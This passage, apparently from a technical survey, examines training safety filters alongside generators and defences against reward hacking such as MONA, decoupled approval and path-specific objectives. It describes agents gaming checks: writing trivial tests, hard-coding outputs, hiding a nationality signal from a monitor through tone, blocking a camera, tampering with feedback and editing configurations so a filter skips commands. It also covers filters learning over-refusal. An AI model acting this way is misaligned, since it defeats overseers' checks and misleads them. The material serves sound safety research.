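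Calibration also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Suppose the developer calibrates the filter when 20% of proposals are unsafe shortcuts, and training then reduces that share to 1%. If safe and unsafe outputs each still look the same to the filter, the odds that an output with a given score is unsafe fall by a factor of about 25. An output scored at 4.8% now has a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. To keep blocking only outputs with at least a 4.8% chance of being unsafe, the developer would have to raise the score threshold to about 55%. Leaving it at 4.8% would block many harmless outputs.

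The choice between two filters can change for the same reason. *Safety-Flag* compares filters by their average cost, which for a share $\pi$ of unsafe outputs and a cost ratio $k$ is

$$(1-\pi)\times\text{false reject rate} + \pi\,k\times\text{false accept rate}$$

At the 20-to-1 ratio, the running example's filter, whose error rates are both 5%, has an average penalty of 0.24 per output. A stricter filter that rejects 15% of harmless outputs and accepts 1% of shortcuts has an average penalty of 0.16. If only 1% of proposals are shortcuts, the original filter is better, with an average penalty of 0.06 compared with 0.15 for the stricter one.

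### Putting the costs into the reward

A developer can also train the costs into the filter, which avoids the need for an adjustable score. The filter gets a reward of 0 for a correct verdict, $-c_{\text{accept}}$ for a false accept and $-c_{\text{reject}}$ for a false reject. The gradient on the log-odds of accepting output $y$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(y)} = G(y)\,p(y)\,\big(1-p(y)\big)\,\big[(1-h(y))\,c_{\text{reject}} - h(y)\,c_{\text{accept}}\big]$$

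This is the earlier formula for task reward, with $r(y)-v$ replaced by a safety term. For a shortcut, the term was +1.0 under task reward. Under the safety reward it is −20, if the penalty is 1 for a false reject and 20 for a false accept. The term is +1 for a safe answer, even a useless one, so usefulness no longer affects the filter's verdict.

GRPO can erase the ratio between the penalties for accepting an unsafe output and rejecting a safe one. When the filter samples several verdicts on one output whose label is known, the rewards in that group take only two values, such as −20 for accepting an unsafe output and 0 for rejecting it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of −1 and 0 would. Where the filter can't tell safe and unsafe outputs apart, it therefore accepts them whenever fewer than half are unsafe, whatever penalties the developer set.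 The developer can restore the ratio by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, or by giving each unsafe example 20 times the weight in the update.

### Labelling rejected outputs

The easiest labels to collect come from outputs that took effect, because logs and incident reports record what went wrong. But the filter accepted all of those outputs. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of an employer who sees how well a candidate does the job only after hiring them.

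A filter trained only on accepted outputs can't learn about its false rejects. In the running example, it rejects 230 of 1,000 proposals, and the 40 harmless ones among them are never labeled. Its training data also contains few unsafe outputs, because only 10 of the 200 shortcuts pass. Those 10 may differ from the rest in whatever way got them past the filter.

Labels on accepted outputs can also be misleading when the original decision used information that the filter lacks. Suppose a human reviewer knows what the user authorised, while the filter reads only the command. If a command is unsafe in 30% of cases, and the reviewer accepts 5% of the unsafe uses and 95% of the safe ones, only 2.2% of the accepted uses are unsafe. A filter trained on those uses would put the command below the 4.8% threshold and accept it every time. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*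 (2023) explains that statistical adjustment can remove this bias only if the data include everything that influenced the decision.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when all the relevant information is recorded. A common correction weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of receiving a label. This fails when the filter uses a hard threshold, because outputs above the threshold have no chance of a label and no weighting of the other cases can make up for their absence.

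The remedy is to label a random share of rejected outputs too. A rejected output still exists, so a person can usually judge it without executing it, whereas a bank can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Labelling a random tenth of the 230 rejections takes 23 labels, and counting each one ten times makes up for the rejections left out. The selection has to be random because, if the developer labels only the rejections that users appeal, the labels reflect who complains.

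A random sample of accepted outputs also needs to be labelled, and it has to be larger because false accepts are rare. In the running example, about 1.3% of accepted outputs are unsafe, so finding 20 false accepts takes about 1,540 labels. Where rejections are rare, labelling all of them may be practical. OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, for example, included only seven denials.

The safety label for an agent's action must not depend on the action's consequences, because an action the filter rejects has none. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs coding and computer-use agents in controlled environments and labels a run unsafe if the agent makes an unauthorised tool call, whether or not the call succeeds, or produces a harmful artefact. An agent that reads a planted instruction to steal credentials and refuses to follow it counts as safe.

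### Keeping task reward out of the filter

Good labels don't help if task reward still trains the accept decision. Developers can prevent this by freezing the filter, masking its decisions, or giving the filter its own weights and reward.

| Method | How it blocks task reward | Cost | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the filter | No update changes its weights | A second model in memory | The filter doesn't adapt as the generator changes |
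| Masking its decisions in a shared model | The task update leaves out the filter's tokens | Little beyond careful bookkeeping | Updates to the generator still move the verdict |
| Separate weights and a separate reward | Task reward never updates the filter's weights | A second model, a second training run and a steady supply of labels | The filter learns any errors in the safety reward |

A filter with its own weights still drifts, just as the earlier derivation predicts, if the training code applies task reward to its verdicts. It therefore needs a separate reward as well as separate weights.

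Masking has to cover everything the filter writes, including any reasoning before its verdict, because that reasoning largely determines the verdict. If a developer masks only the verdict, task reward can still reinforce whatever reasoning led the filter to accept.

Developers who lack the resources for two full models can train two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, on top of one frozen base model, with one adapter for the generator and one for the filter. The two roles then share no trainable weights, so updating the generator can't change how the filter judges a given output. The frozen base model limits how much either role can learn.

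Task reward can also influence the filter through the developer's choices. A developer who picks the filter version or threshold with the highest task score selects for permissive filters, even without any gradient. The procedure in *Masked Erosion* similarly deleted safeguards that slowed the agent down. In its two simpler environments, *FAITH* instead selected the safest of three late checkpoints and used task return only to break ties.

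### Retraining as the generator changes

A frozen filter can become less effective as the generator changes. If the generator learns to propose only the versions of the shortcut that pass a hard threshold, the share of proposed shortcuts that pass rises from 5% to 100%. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the general form of this problem, in which a deployed model changes the population it evaluates and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for accepted cases. The paper calls training on accepted cases alone the naive solution.

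Retraining can follow a fixed cycle. The developer pauses the generator, samples its current outputs, and labels random shares of the accepted and rejected ones. The developer then trains the filter on these labels together with older ones, recalibrates it, and resets the threshold. Generator training resumes with the new filter held fixed. The older labels are needed because a generator that has stopped proposing shortcuts provides almost no examples of them, and a filter trained only on the generator's current outputs could lose the ability to detect them.

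The evidence on how often to retrain the filter is mixed. Singh and colleagues found that a verifier trained on programs written in advance worked less well than one trained on the generator's current programs. In contrast, *FAITH* found that training a new task policy through an already trained, frozen filter gave nearly the same results as training both together. In one environment, safety was 99.98% with the frozen filter and 100% with joint training; in another, it was 100% with both. The filter had trained on randomly sampled actions as well as proposed ones, so a new policy was less likely to propose actions unlike those in the filter's training data. Random sampling can cover a robot's possible movements far better than a language model's possible outputs.

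### Separate modules in robotics

Robotics researchers were early to divide safety and task performance between two learned policies. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) presents SEditor, in which a utility maximizer proposes an action $\hat a$ and a safety editor adjusts it to produce the executed action $a$. The editor can override the proposal completely, but its design favours small changes.

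Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected future task reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_c(s,a)$ the expected future safety reward, which is −1 for each violation. The two policies maximise different quantities:

$$\text{utility maximizer: } Q(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{safety editor: } -d(a,\hat a) + \lambda\,Q_c(s,a)$$

$$d(a,\hat a) = \max\big(0,\; Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The distance $d$ is the task value that the edit loses. The weight $\lambda$ rises while violations exceed a target, which Yu and colleagues set at one per 2,000 steps. The developer therefore chooses an acceptable violation rate, and training adjusts $\lambda$ to enforce it.

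This design separates the roles but includes task value in the editor's objective. Whenever an edit reduces task value, the editor in effect maximises $Q + \lambda Q_c$, so a large enough task gain can outweigh a small risk. The violation target limits violations only on average, so training can concentrate the permitted ones where they yield the most task reward.

Yu and colleagues also tested a version in which $d$ is just the distance between the two actions, without task value. It worked about as well on 12 robot navigation tasks. On two car-racing tasks it earned much less reward, and on the one with obstacles it barely improved during training. Excluding task value from the filter can therefore greatly reduce reward when actions that are close together have very different results.

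Each method's score was its task performance relative to an unconstrained method, multiplied by a penalty for exceeding the violation target. Over the 14 tasks, SEditor averaged 1.10, the unconstrained method 0.03, and the best of the other methods 0.67. That last method used a single policy network of twice the size, so SEditor's advantage doesn't come only from having more weights. SEditor learned about danger by causing violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator. Its violation rate also sometimes oscillated around the target.

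*FAITH* removes task value from the filter's loss. Its safety critic, $H(s,a)$, estimates the worst future harm after action $a$ if the robot does its best to avoid harm from then on. A value of 0 or below means that the robot can stay safe. The filter then minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; H(s,a)+\delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the executed action close to the proposed one, and the second penalises predicted harm. When every available action is harmful, the same formula favours the least harmful one.

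Each update to the task policy keeps the filter fixed and credits the proposed action with the task reward that followed the executed one.

In simulation, a humanoid robot with the filter avoided protected areas while walking in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered task return. When a push disturbed the robot at the start, it avoided them in 85.45% of episodes, compared with 21.53% without a filter and 84.52% with the safest conventional filter. The filter reduced return more in this test, from 123 to 80, because the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

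In a test on a simpler task, using a quarter of the usual maximum $\lambda$ reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%, so an error in setting the penalty for harm can undo the separation entirely. When the filter was added only after the task policy had been trained, the policy's return on a driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0. *FAITH* also runs a backup policy during training to collect examples of low-harm actions that the task policy might not propose. Without those examples, average safety in the first task fell to 84% and varied widely between runs. The critic was then judging actions it had little data on, which resembles the missing-label problem.

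The learned filter has no formal guarantee, and the trials on a physical robot were demonstrations without safety statistics.

### Rewarding the verdict in language models

A robot's safety reward comes from the environment, because the simulator reports collisions. For language models, developers usually reward the filter for matching a label. Feng and colleagues' method, GuardPO, trains a filter that reads a record of what an agent did, writes a rationale and ends with "safe" or "unsafe". The filter gets +1 if the verdict matches the label, −1 if it doesn't, and a separate penalty if the software can't read the verdict.

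GuardPO also addresses the imbalance between a short verdict and the long text before it. Every token still gets the same advantage, but GuardPO averages the loss separately over the rationale and over the last 12 tokens, which contain the verdict. It then gives the second average double weight. With a 300-token rationale, this raises the verdict region's share of the weight from about 4% under ordinary token averaging to two thirds.

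GuardPO started from a filter trained by imitation on labelled examples and raised its accuracy on records from four agents: from 82% to 94% for Claude Code, from 91% to 95.5% for Codex, from 75% to 86.5% for Hermes and from 74% to 87.5% for OpenClaw. Each test set had 200 records, collected with the same infrastructure as the training data. On one external benchmark, the filter was 0.8 points less accurate after GuardPO than after imitation alone.

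The reward counts false accepts and false rejects equally, so the threshold that maximizes it is 50%. GuardPO subtracts the batch average without dividing by the spread, so a developer could replace the −1 for a false accept with a larger penalty, and the update would reflect the larger penalty.

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards an intermediate step. Its filter first selects relevant rules from a library of safety policies, then reads them and gives a verdict. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores, each 0 or 1, for a valid format, a selection that includes the correct policy, and a verdict that matches the label. None of these scores evaluates the written rationale. Across six benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for detecting unsafe behaviour from 86.95 to 88.15, although the score on one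 benchmark fell from 72.2 to 62.8. Without policy selection, the average was 85.83.

Both experiments show that rewarding a filter for its verdicts can improve how it judges recorded behaviour. Neither experiment trained a generator against the filter, so they don't show how well the filter would work once a generator adapts to it.

### Training a feedback agent alongside the generator

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained both roles together in a system called WaltzRL. A conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent sets two flags, one for unsafe content and one for refusing a harmless request. If either flag is true, the feedback agent gives advice and the conversation agent revises the answer. Otherwise, the user receives the draft unchanged. The experiments allowed one revision, which was sent without another check. Both agents started as copies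 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had separate weights.

The conversation agent's reward, $R_c$, is 1 if the answer is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

$$R_f = 0.65\,R_{\text{DIR}}\,R_{\text{label}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if both flags match those of a judge model, WildGuard, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the software can read the output. $R_{\text{DIR}}$, the dynamic improvement reward, is $R_c$ for the revised answer minus $R_c$ for the original.

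Zhang and colleagues trained the agents in two stages. In the first, they froze the conversation agent while the feedback agent learned to set its flags. In the second, they trained both agents and removed the middle term of the formula. Most first answers were acceptable by then, and removing the term was meant to keep the flags from overfitting to that imbalance.

The formula determines what the feedback agent earns in each case:

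| First answer | Flags | What follows | Reward in stage 1 | Reward in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Correct | The revision fixes it | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Faulty | Correct | The revision doesn't fix it | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | Wrong | Any result | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Acceptable | Correct | The answer goes out | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Acceptable | Wrong | An unneeded revision | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If revisions fix 80% of correctly flagged faults, missing a fault in stage 1 lowers the expected reward by 0.77 and a false alarm lowers it by 0.25, so the feedback agent should flag an answer when the chance of a fault exceeds about 25%. In stage 2 a false alarm doesn't lower the reward, so the best strategy is to flag every answer that might be faulty. Even a revision that ruins a good answer carries no penalty, because the reward multiplies the negative $R_{\text{DIR}}$ by zero when the flag is wrong.

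After training, the agent flagged 6.7% of ordinary instructions for revision, down from 42.6% before training. On prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, however, it flagged 29.9% after stage 1 alone and 43.1% after both stages. This increase is consistent with a reward that does not penalize false alarms, but some of the additional flags may have been correct, since label accuracy also rose slightly.

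The next table gives the share of unsafe answers, averaged over three sets of attack prompts, and the share of refusals, averaged over two sets of harmless prompts. The safeguard is Llama Guard 4, which replaces flagged answers with refusals.

| System | Unsafe answers | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with safeguard | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
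| Conversation agent trained alone, with safeguard | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Both agents, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

WaltzRL did best on both measures, and stage 2 contributed much of the gain. Stage 2 reduced the rate of unsafe answers on one set of attacks from 11.7% to 4.6%, and the rate of refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 35.1% to 9.9%.

Better first answers and more useful advice probably explain more of the gain than better flags do. The flags agreed with the judge on only 70.1% of the attack prompts and 60.6% of the harmless ones. The untrained model's flags had agreed on 63.9% of the same harmless prompts. A developer who wants a filter that can block outputs should therefore measure its verdicts separately.

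### When the safety reward is itself a proxy

A safety reward is also an imperfect measure, so a filter can learn to satisfy it without becoming safer. Setting the label before the filter gives its verdict prevents one form of this, always-yes collapse, in which a model trains on its own approvals. The verdict can't change the label, so the filter can raise its reward only by matching the label.

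The filter still learns from any errors in the labels. If the labeller misses half of all unsafe outputs at random, the filter estimates half the true probability of harm. Its 4.8% threshold then corresponds to a true risk of about 9.5%, which the developer can correct by lowering the threshold to 2.4%. But if the labeller always misses one kind of shortcut and catches every other kind, the filter learns to rate that kind as safe, and changing the threshold can't correct the error.

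The reward can also measure the wrong thing. In *RePolicy*, the filter may select up to five policies, and it earns the policy reward if the correct one is among them. During training, the share of selections that included the correct policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%, but the average number of policies selected also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting more policies. The filter rarely chose decoy policies, so the additional choices were at least plausible, but the reward did not penalize them.

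WaltzRL used WildGuard both to label the training data and to score the results, so an unsafe answer that WildGuard mistakes for safe counts as safe in both. This could distort the comparison with the original model most. The conversation agent trained alone also learned from WildGuard's labels, so its 12.2% is a fairer baseline for WaltzRL's 3.7%, although two agents may learn to exploit more of WildGuard's errors than one.

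The feedback agent's reward raises a separate problem, because $R_{\text{DIR}}$ depends on what the conversation agent writes next. The feedback agent gets no reward for good advice that the conversation agent ignores, and it is rewarded for poor advice if the revision happens to succeed. The reward for the same advice also changes as the conversation agent trains. Zhang and colleagues accept this dependence as the source of cooperation between the two agents, and leave feedback agents that work with any conversation agent to future work.

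Rewarding improvement only when the flags are correct limits the improvement reward's effect on the flags. In a comparison with the conversation agent frozen, this rule and one that rewarded improvement regardless of the flags both produced useful advice, but the labels were less accurate under the second rule. Rewarding an agent only for the other agent's success does little to train it to judge accurately.

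The dependence is also less dangerous in WaltzRL because $R_c$ comes from safety and refusal labels and contains no task reward. If a developer replaced $R_c$ with task reward, the condition on the flags would still keep the filter from being rewarded for flagging a safe answer and suggesting a shortcut. But the filter could be rewarded for correctly flagging one shortcut and suggesting another that earns more task reward, so its advice could become unsafe even while its flags stayed accurate.

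## Limiting which later outcomes can reinforce a step

When an episode has many steps, task reward can also reinforce an early step that weakens the filter. If a coding agent edits a configuration file so that the filter skips later commands, then runs an unsafe shortcut, the edit gets credit along with the shortcut.

A developer can prevent this by changing what reinforces a step. MONA replaces later results with an overseer's judgement of the step. In decoupled approval, the overseer judges an action sampled separately from the one the system carries out. Path-specific objectives keep the outcome reward but exclude the part that arrives through a route the developer has ruled out. As before, formulas and running-example numbers without a named source are derivations.

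### Rewarding a step by judgement instead of results

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose it as a defence against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises the reward of that step plus the later rewards:

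$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's approval in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but must not look at what the action led to.

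With a policy gradient, this takes little new code. The developer collects whole episodes, splits each into single-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and runs the usual update. A reward at step 5 then can't reinforce a decision at step 2. Farquhar and colleagues use influence diagrams to prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

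In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes code to solve the problem. A fixed copy of Gemini rates the tests for validity and correctness but is not told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs per method. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

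Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's reward also reinforced the tests. The test rating had a tenth of the weight of the code reward, so shortening the code by 50 characters added as much reward as a perfect test rating. Under ordinary training, worse tests therefore increased the total reward if they allowed slightly shorter code.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used a list that was already in order, and the model's code returned its input unchanged. Later in training, its code returned a constant. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list, and it earned less training reward but did better on separate tests that covered the problems properly. Farquhar and colleagues report these results as training curves, without final scores.

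Blocking the later reward doesn't fully explain why the MONA model wrote good tests. A trivial test can still be correct, so a rating based on correctness alone would give it full marks. Daniel Filan raised this on his podcast AXRP with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, who replied that the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests. The developers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment shows that credit from the code step caused the hack, but the good tests may be due in large part to the rater favouring comprehensive tests, which nobody had asked it to do.

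The second experiment is structured more like a filter. The model summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right decision every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

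The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality and found almost none. Its summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues switched only the nationality in the application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

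In a variant of this experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen decision-making model and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The MONA model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model already responded to tone. A frozen filter's decision is therefore a poor source of approval for a generator, which would learn to write whatever leads the filter to accept its output.

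### What each step would earn in the running example

MONA would reward the generator with the overseer's rating of each proposal, made without knowing the filter's verdict or the task score. Suppose the overseer rates safe answers 0.5. It rates a shortcut 0 if it notices that the shortcut skips verification, and 1 if it mistakes the shortcut for a full solution. The shortcut's average rating then equals the overseer's miss rate, so training favours the shortcut over the safe answer if the overseer misses it more than half the time. If the overseer always misses one version of the shortcut, the generator learns to propose that version.

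MONA removes the generator's incentive to evade the filter, but it also removes the signal that steers the generator away from shortcuts when a fixed filter refuses them. The overseer has to supply that information instead.

Applying MONA to the filter takes more care. The accept decision is the last one before the task reward arrives, so the task reward counts as its immediate reward. Splitting the episode into single steps therefore removes task reward from the generator's training but not from the filter's. The table shows the filter's reward, assuming that the overseer adds 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and that a rejection is a refusal.

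| Filter's decision | Task reward alone | Task reward plus approval | Approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a safe answer | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reject a safe answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept a shortcut | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reject a shortcut | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

If the filter earns both task reward and safety reward, accepting a shortcut and rejecting it earn the same total. Training then favors accepting if the overseer even occasionally approves a false accept. The developer therefore has to remove task reward from the accept step, leaving the filter with only a safety reward. As with the safety labels described earlier, the overseer must judge the filter's verdict without seeing the accepted output's outcome, because an overseer who knows that a deployment succeeded may be too ready to approve the decision that allowed it.

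In longer episodes, MONA also removes the reward for weakening the filter. An overseer who judges the configuration edit on its own has little reason to approve it, and the reward from later shortcuts never reinforces the edit.

### What the overseer does not foresee

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of continuing optimally. They also prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert.

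Real overseers miss the merit of some good moves, and training can't reinforce those moves. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players before they understood that it was brilliant. A coding agent trained with MONA could likewise fail to learn a safe but unfamiliar way to fix a failed deployment. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to try closer monitoring before MONA, and to consider MONA where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

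Experiments in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, measured the trade-off. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. With noisy approval, an agent optimised one step at a time often failed at the task. Optimising over more steps improved performance, but over too many steps the agent learned to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could be optimised over more steps without learning to do so. Developers rarely know how many steps a hack would take, so in practice they can't choose the number of steps to optimise over this way.

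*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested approval models that learn from data. In Farquhar and colleagues' released results, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and never did under MONA with ideal approval. With the best learned approval model, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, and the low figure may partly reflect too little training.

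How the developer constructs the approval matters as much as the algorithm. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. A less strict overseer, like the one in the main experiments, predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues also consider delegating this prediction to a market, but traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality signal, correctly predict a high score and so raise the approval for it. If the overseer plays out the whole episode and bases approval on the final reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

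Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has objected that an overseer who imagines where a step will lead can also be fooled. Filan put Ngo's example to Lindner: an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the reader imagines the finished book, fails to see that it would be propaganda, and approves. That approval reinforces the first step of a long-term plan even though training optimizes only one step ahead. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that the first steps of a hack usually look strange to people, and that training reinforces them only if they look at least as good as an honest plan. This argument is weak for shortcuts that look like routine work, such as a flag that skips a check.

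In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that steps that each look best to people could still add up to a hack. They also stress that MONA does nothing about single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed each test input with its expected output, and the length penalty, not MONA, discouraged this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists hard-coded test solutions among the ways current agents often cheat. A false accept is also a single step, so MONA protects against it only as well as the overseer can judge it.

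### Asking about an action the system did not take

Even when training looks only one step ahead, an agent can gain by interfering with the feedback on its current step. For example, a command might change the file that stores its own rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove this gain by asking the overseer about a different action. Each training step works as follows:

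1. The system samples two actions independently from its current policy $\pi_\theta$: an action $a$ to execute and a query $k$ to ask about.
2. It executes $a$, which may interfere with the feedback.
3. It receives a rating $\tilde d$ for $k$, including any interference from $a$.
4. It updates the probability of $k$ in proportion to the rating, using $\Delta\theta = \eta\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$.

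Suppose tampering adds some amount $c$ to the rating, regardless of which action the query concerns. If $\delta(k)$ is the overseer's true rating, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

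The last expectation is always zero, so the tampering drops out. Like a baseline, it shifts every rating without changing how the actions compare. The split into two terms is valid because the system samples $a$ and $k$ independently.

For example, suppose the overseer rates a safe action 1 and a tampering action 0, and tampering adds 5 to the recorded rating. If the overseer rates the executed action, the recorded rating is 5 for tampering and 1 for the safe action. With separate queries and a policy that tampers 10% of the time, the average recorded rating is 0.5 for tampering and 1.5 for the safe action, which preserves the true difference of 1.

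The proof fails if tampering raises only the ratings of tampering actions. In this example, tampering would then average 0.5 and the safe action 1, so training would still favour the safe action. But once the policy tampered more than 20% of the time, tampering would have the higher average. Decoupling therefore gives less protection against selective tampering once the policy tampers often.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

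| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

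Most of the improvement came from using approval and optimising it one step at a time. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Each result averages only two training runs. The approval came from a network that was trained on the true reward and had much better foresight than a human overseer would.

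Generate-then-filter systems can get part of this protection without a second sample. If an overseer rates a proposal before the system executes it, executing it can't change that rating. Uesato and colleagues explain their method using the same arrangement, in which a person approves each action in advance. If overseers rate the filter's verdicts later, the developer could have them rate a verdict sampled separately from the one the system enforced. Accepting a command that corrupts the safety log would then earn the filter no extra credit on average, provided the corruption distorts all ratings equally.

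Neither arrangement stops a proposal from persuading the overseer. If the generator writes a misleading justification for a shortcut, the overseer reads it whether or not the system runs the command. The distortion then depends on the query, a case the proof excludes.

### Excluding reward that arrives by a chosen route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the outcome reward but remove the part that depends on influencing a chosen part of the environment. They call that part the delicate state. It is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, as a person's political beliefs may be. Training scores an action $a$ as if the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would have after a default action $\bar a$:

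$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad U(a, Z_a)$$

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If training instead scores actions as if the person had stayed on the path, pushing the person earns nothing extra, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, that agent takes the short path, which is now clear.

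What a generator learns depends on which route the developer excludes. Suppose the developer excludes the filter's verdict by scoring every output as if it had the average pass probability, 0.77. The safe answer then scores 0.385 and the shortcut scores 0.77. The generator has no incentive to fool the filter, but it also ignores the filter and learns to propose shortcuts.

Excluding the effects of filter changes from the reward works better. The developer keeps a copy of the original filter and grants the task reward only if that copy would also have accepted the output. In the example at the start of this section, the edited configuration lets every shortcut through, but a shortcut's expected credit stays at 0.05, compared with 0.475 for a safe answer. Running a stored filter is much easier than predicting how a person's beliefs would have developed. The generator can still exploit errors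 in the original filter.

Task reward reaches the filter only through the execution of outputs it accepts. Excluding that route removes all task reward from the filter, so it has the same effect as masking, and the filter still needs a safety reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that decoupled approval fits their framework, with the feedback mechanism as the delicate state. They also identify two general limits. First, beyond a single step, experiments alone usually can't establish how much reward arrived by a given route, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Second, an agent may still change the delicate state as a side effect. In a simulated recommender system, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little effect on accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift because users came to like whatever the system showed them. If the filter's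 verdict shares weights with the generator, training the generator can likewise change the verdict as a side effect, even when the generator has no incentive to change it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes methods like this as hiding an incentive, because training deliberately uses an inaccurate causal model. It also notes that the right causal diagram is often ambiguous. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an incentive to influence more broadly, based on how the environment works and not only on what the agent can learn in training. By that definition, the coding agent could still have an incentive to edit the configuration file even after training stops rewarding the edit.

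### Why more precise credit can speed up drift

Most research on credit assignment for language models tries to identify which decisions caused the outcome reward. Zhang surveys 69 papers published up to July 2026 and classifies 56 of them as core methods because they change how a signal derived from the outcome is spread across actions. These methods address the problem of having only a single score at the end of a long episode. An answer to a hard maths problem can exceed 10,000 tokens, and an agent's episode can exceed 100,000.

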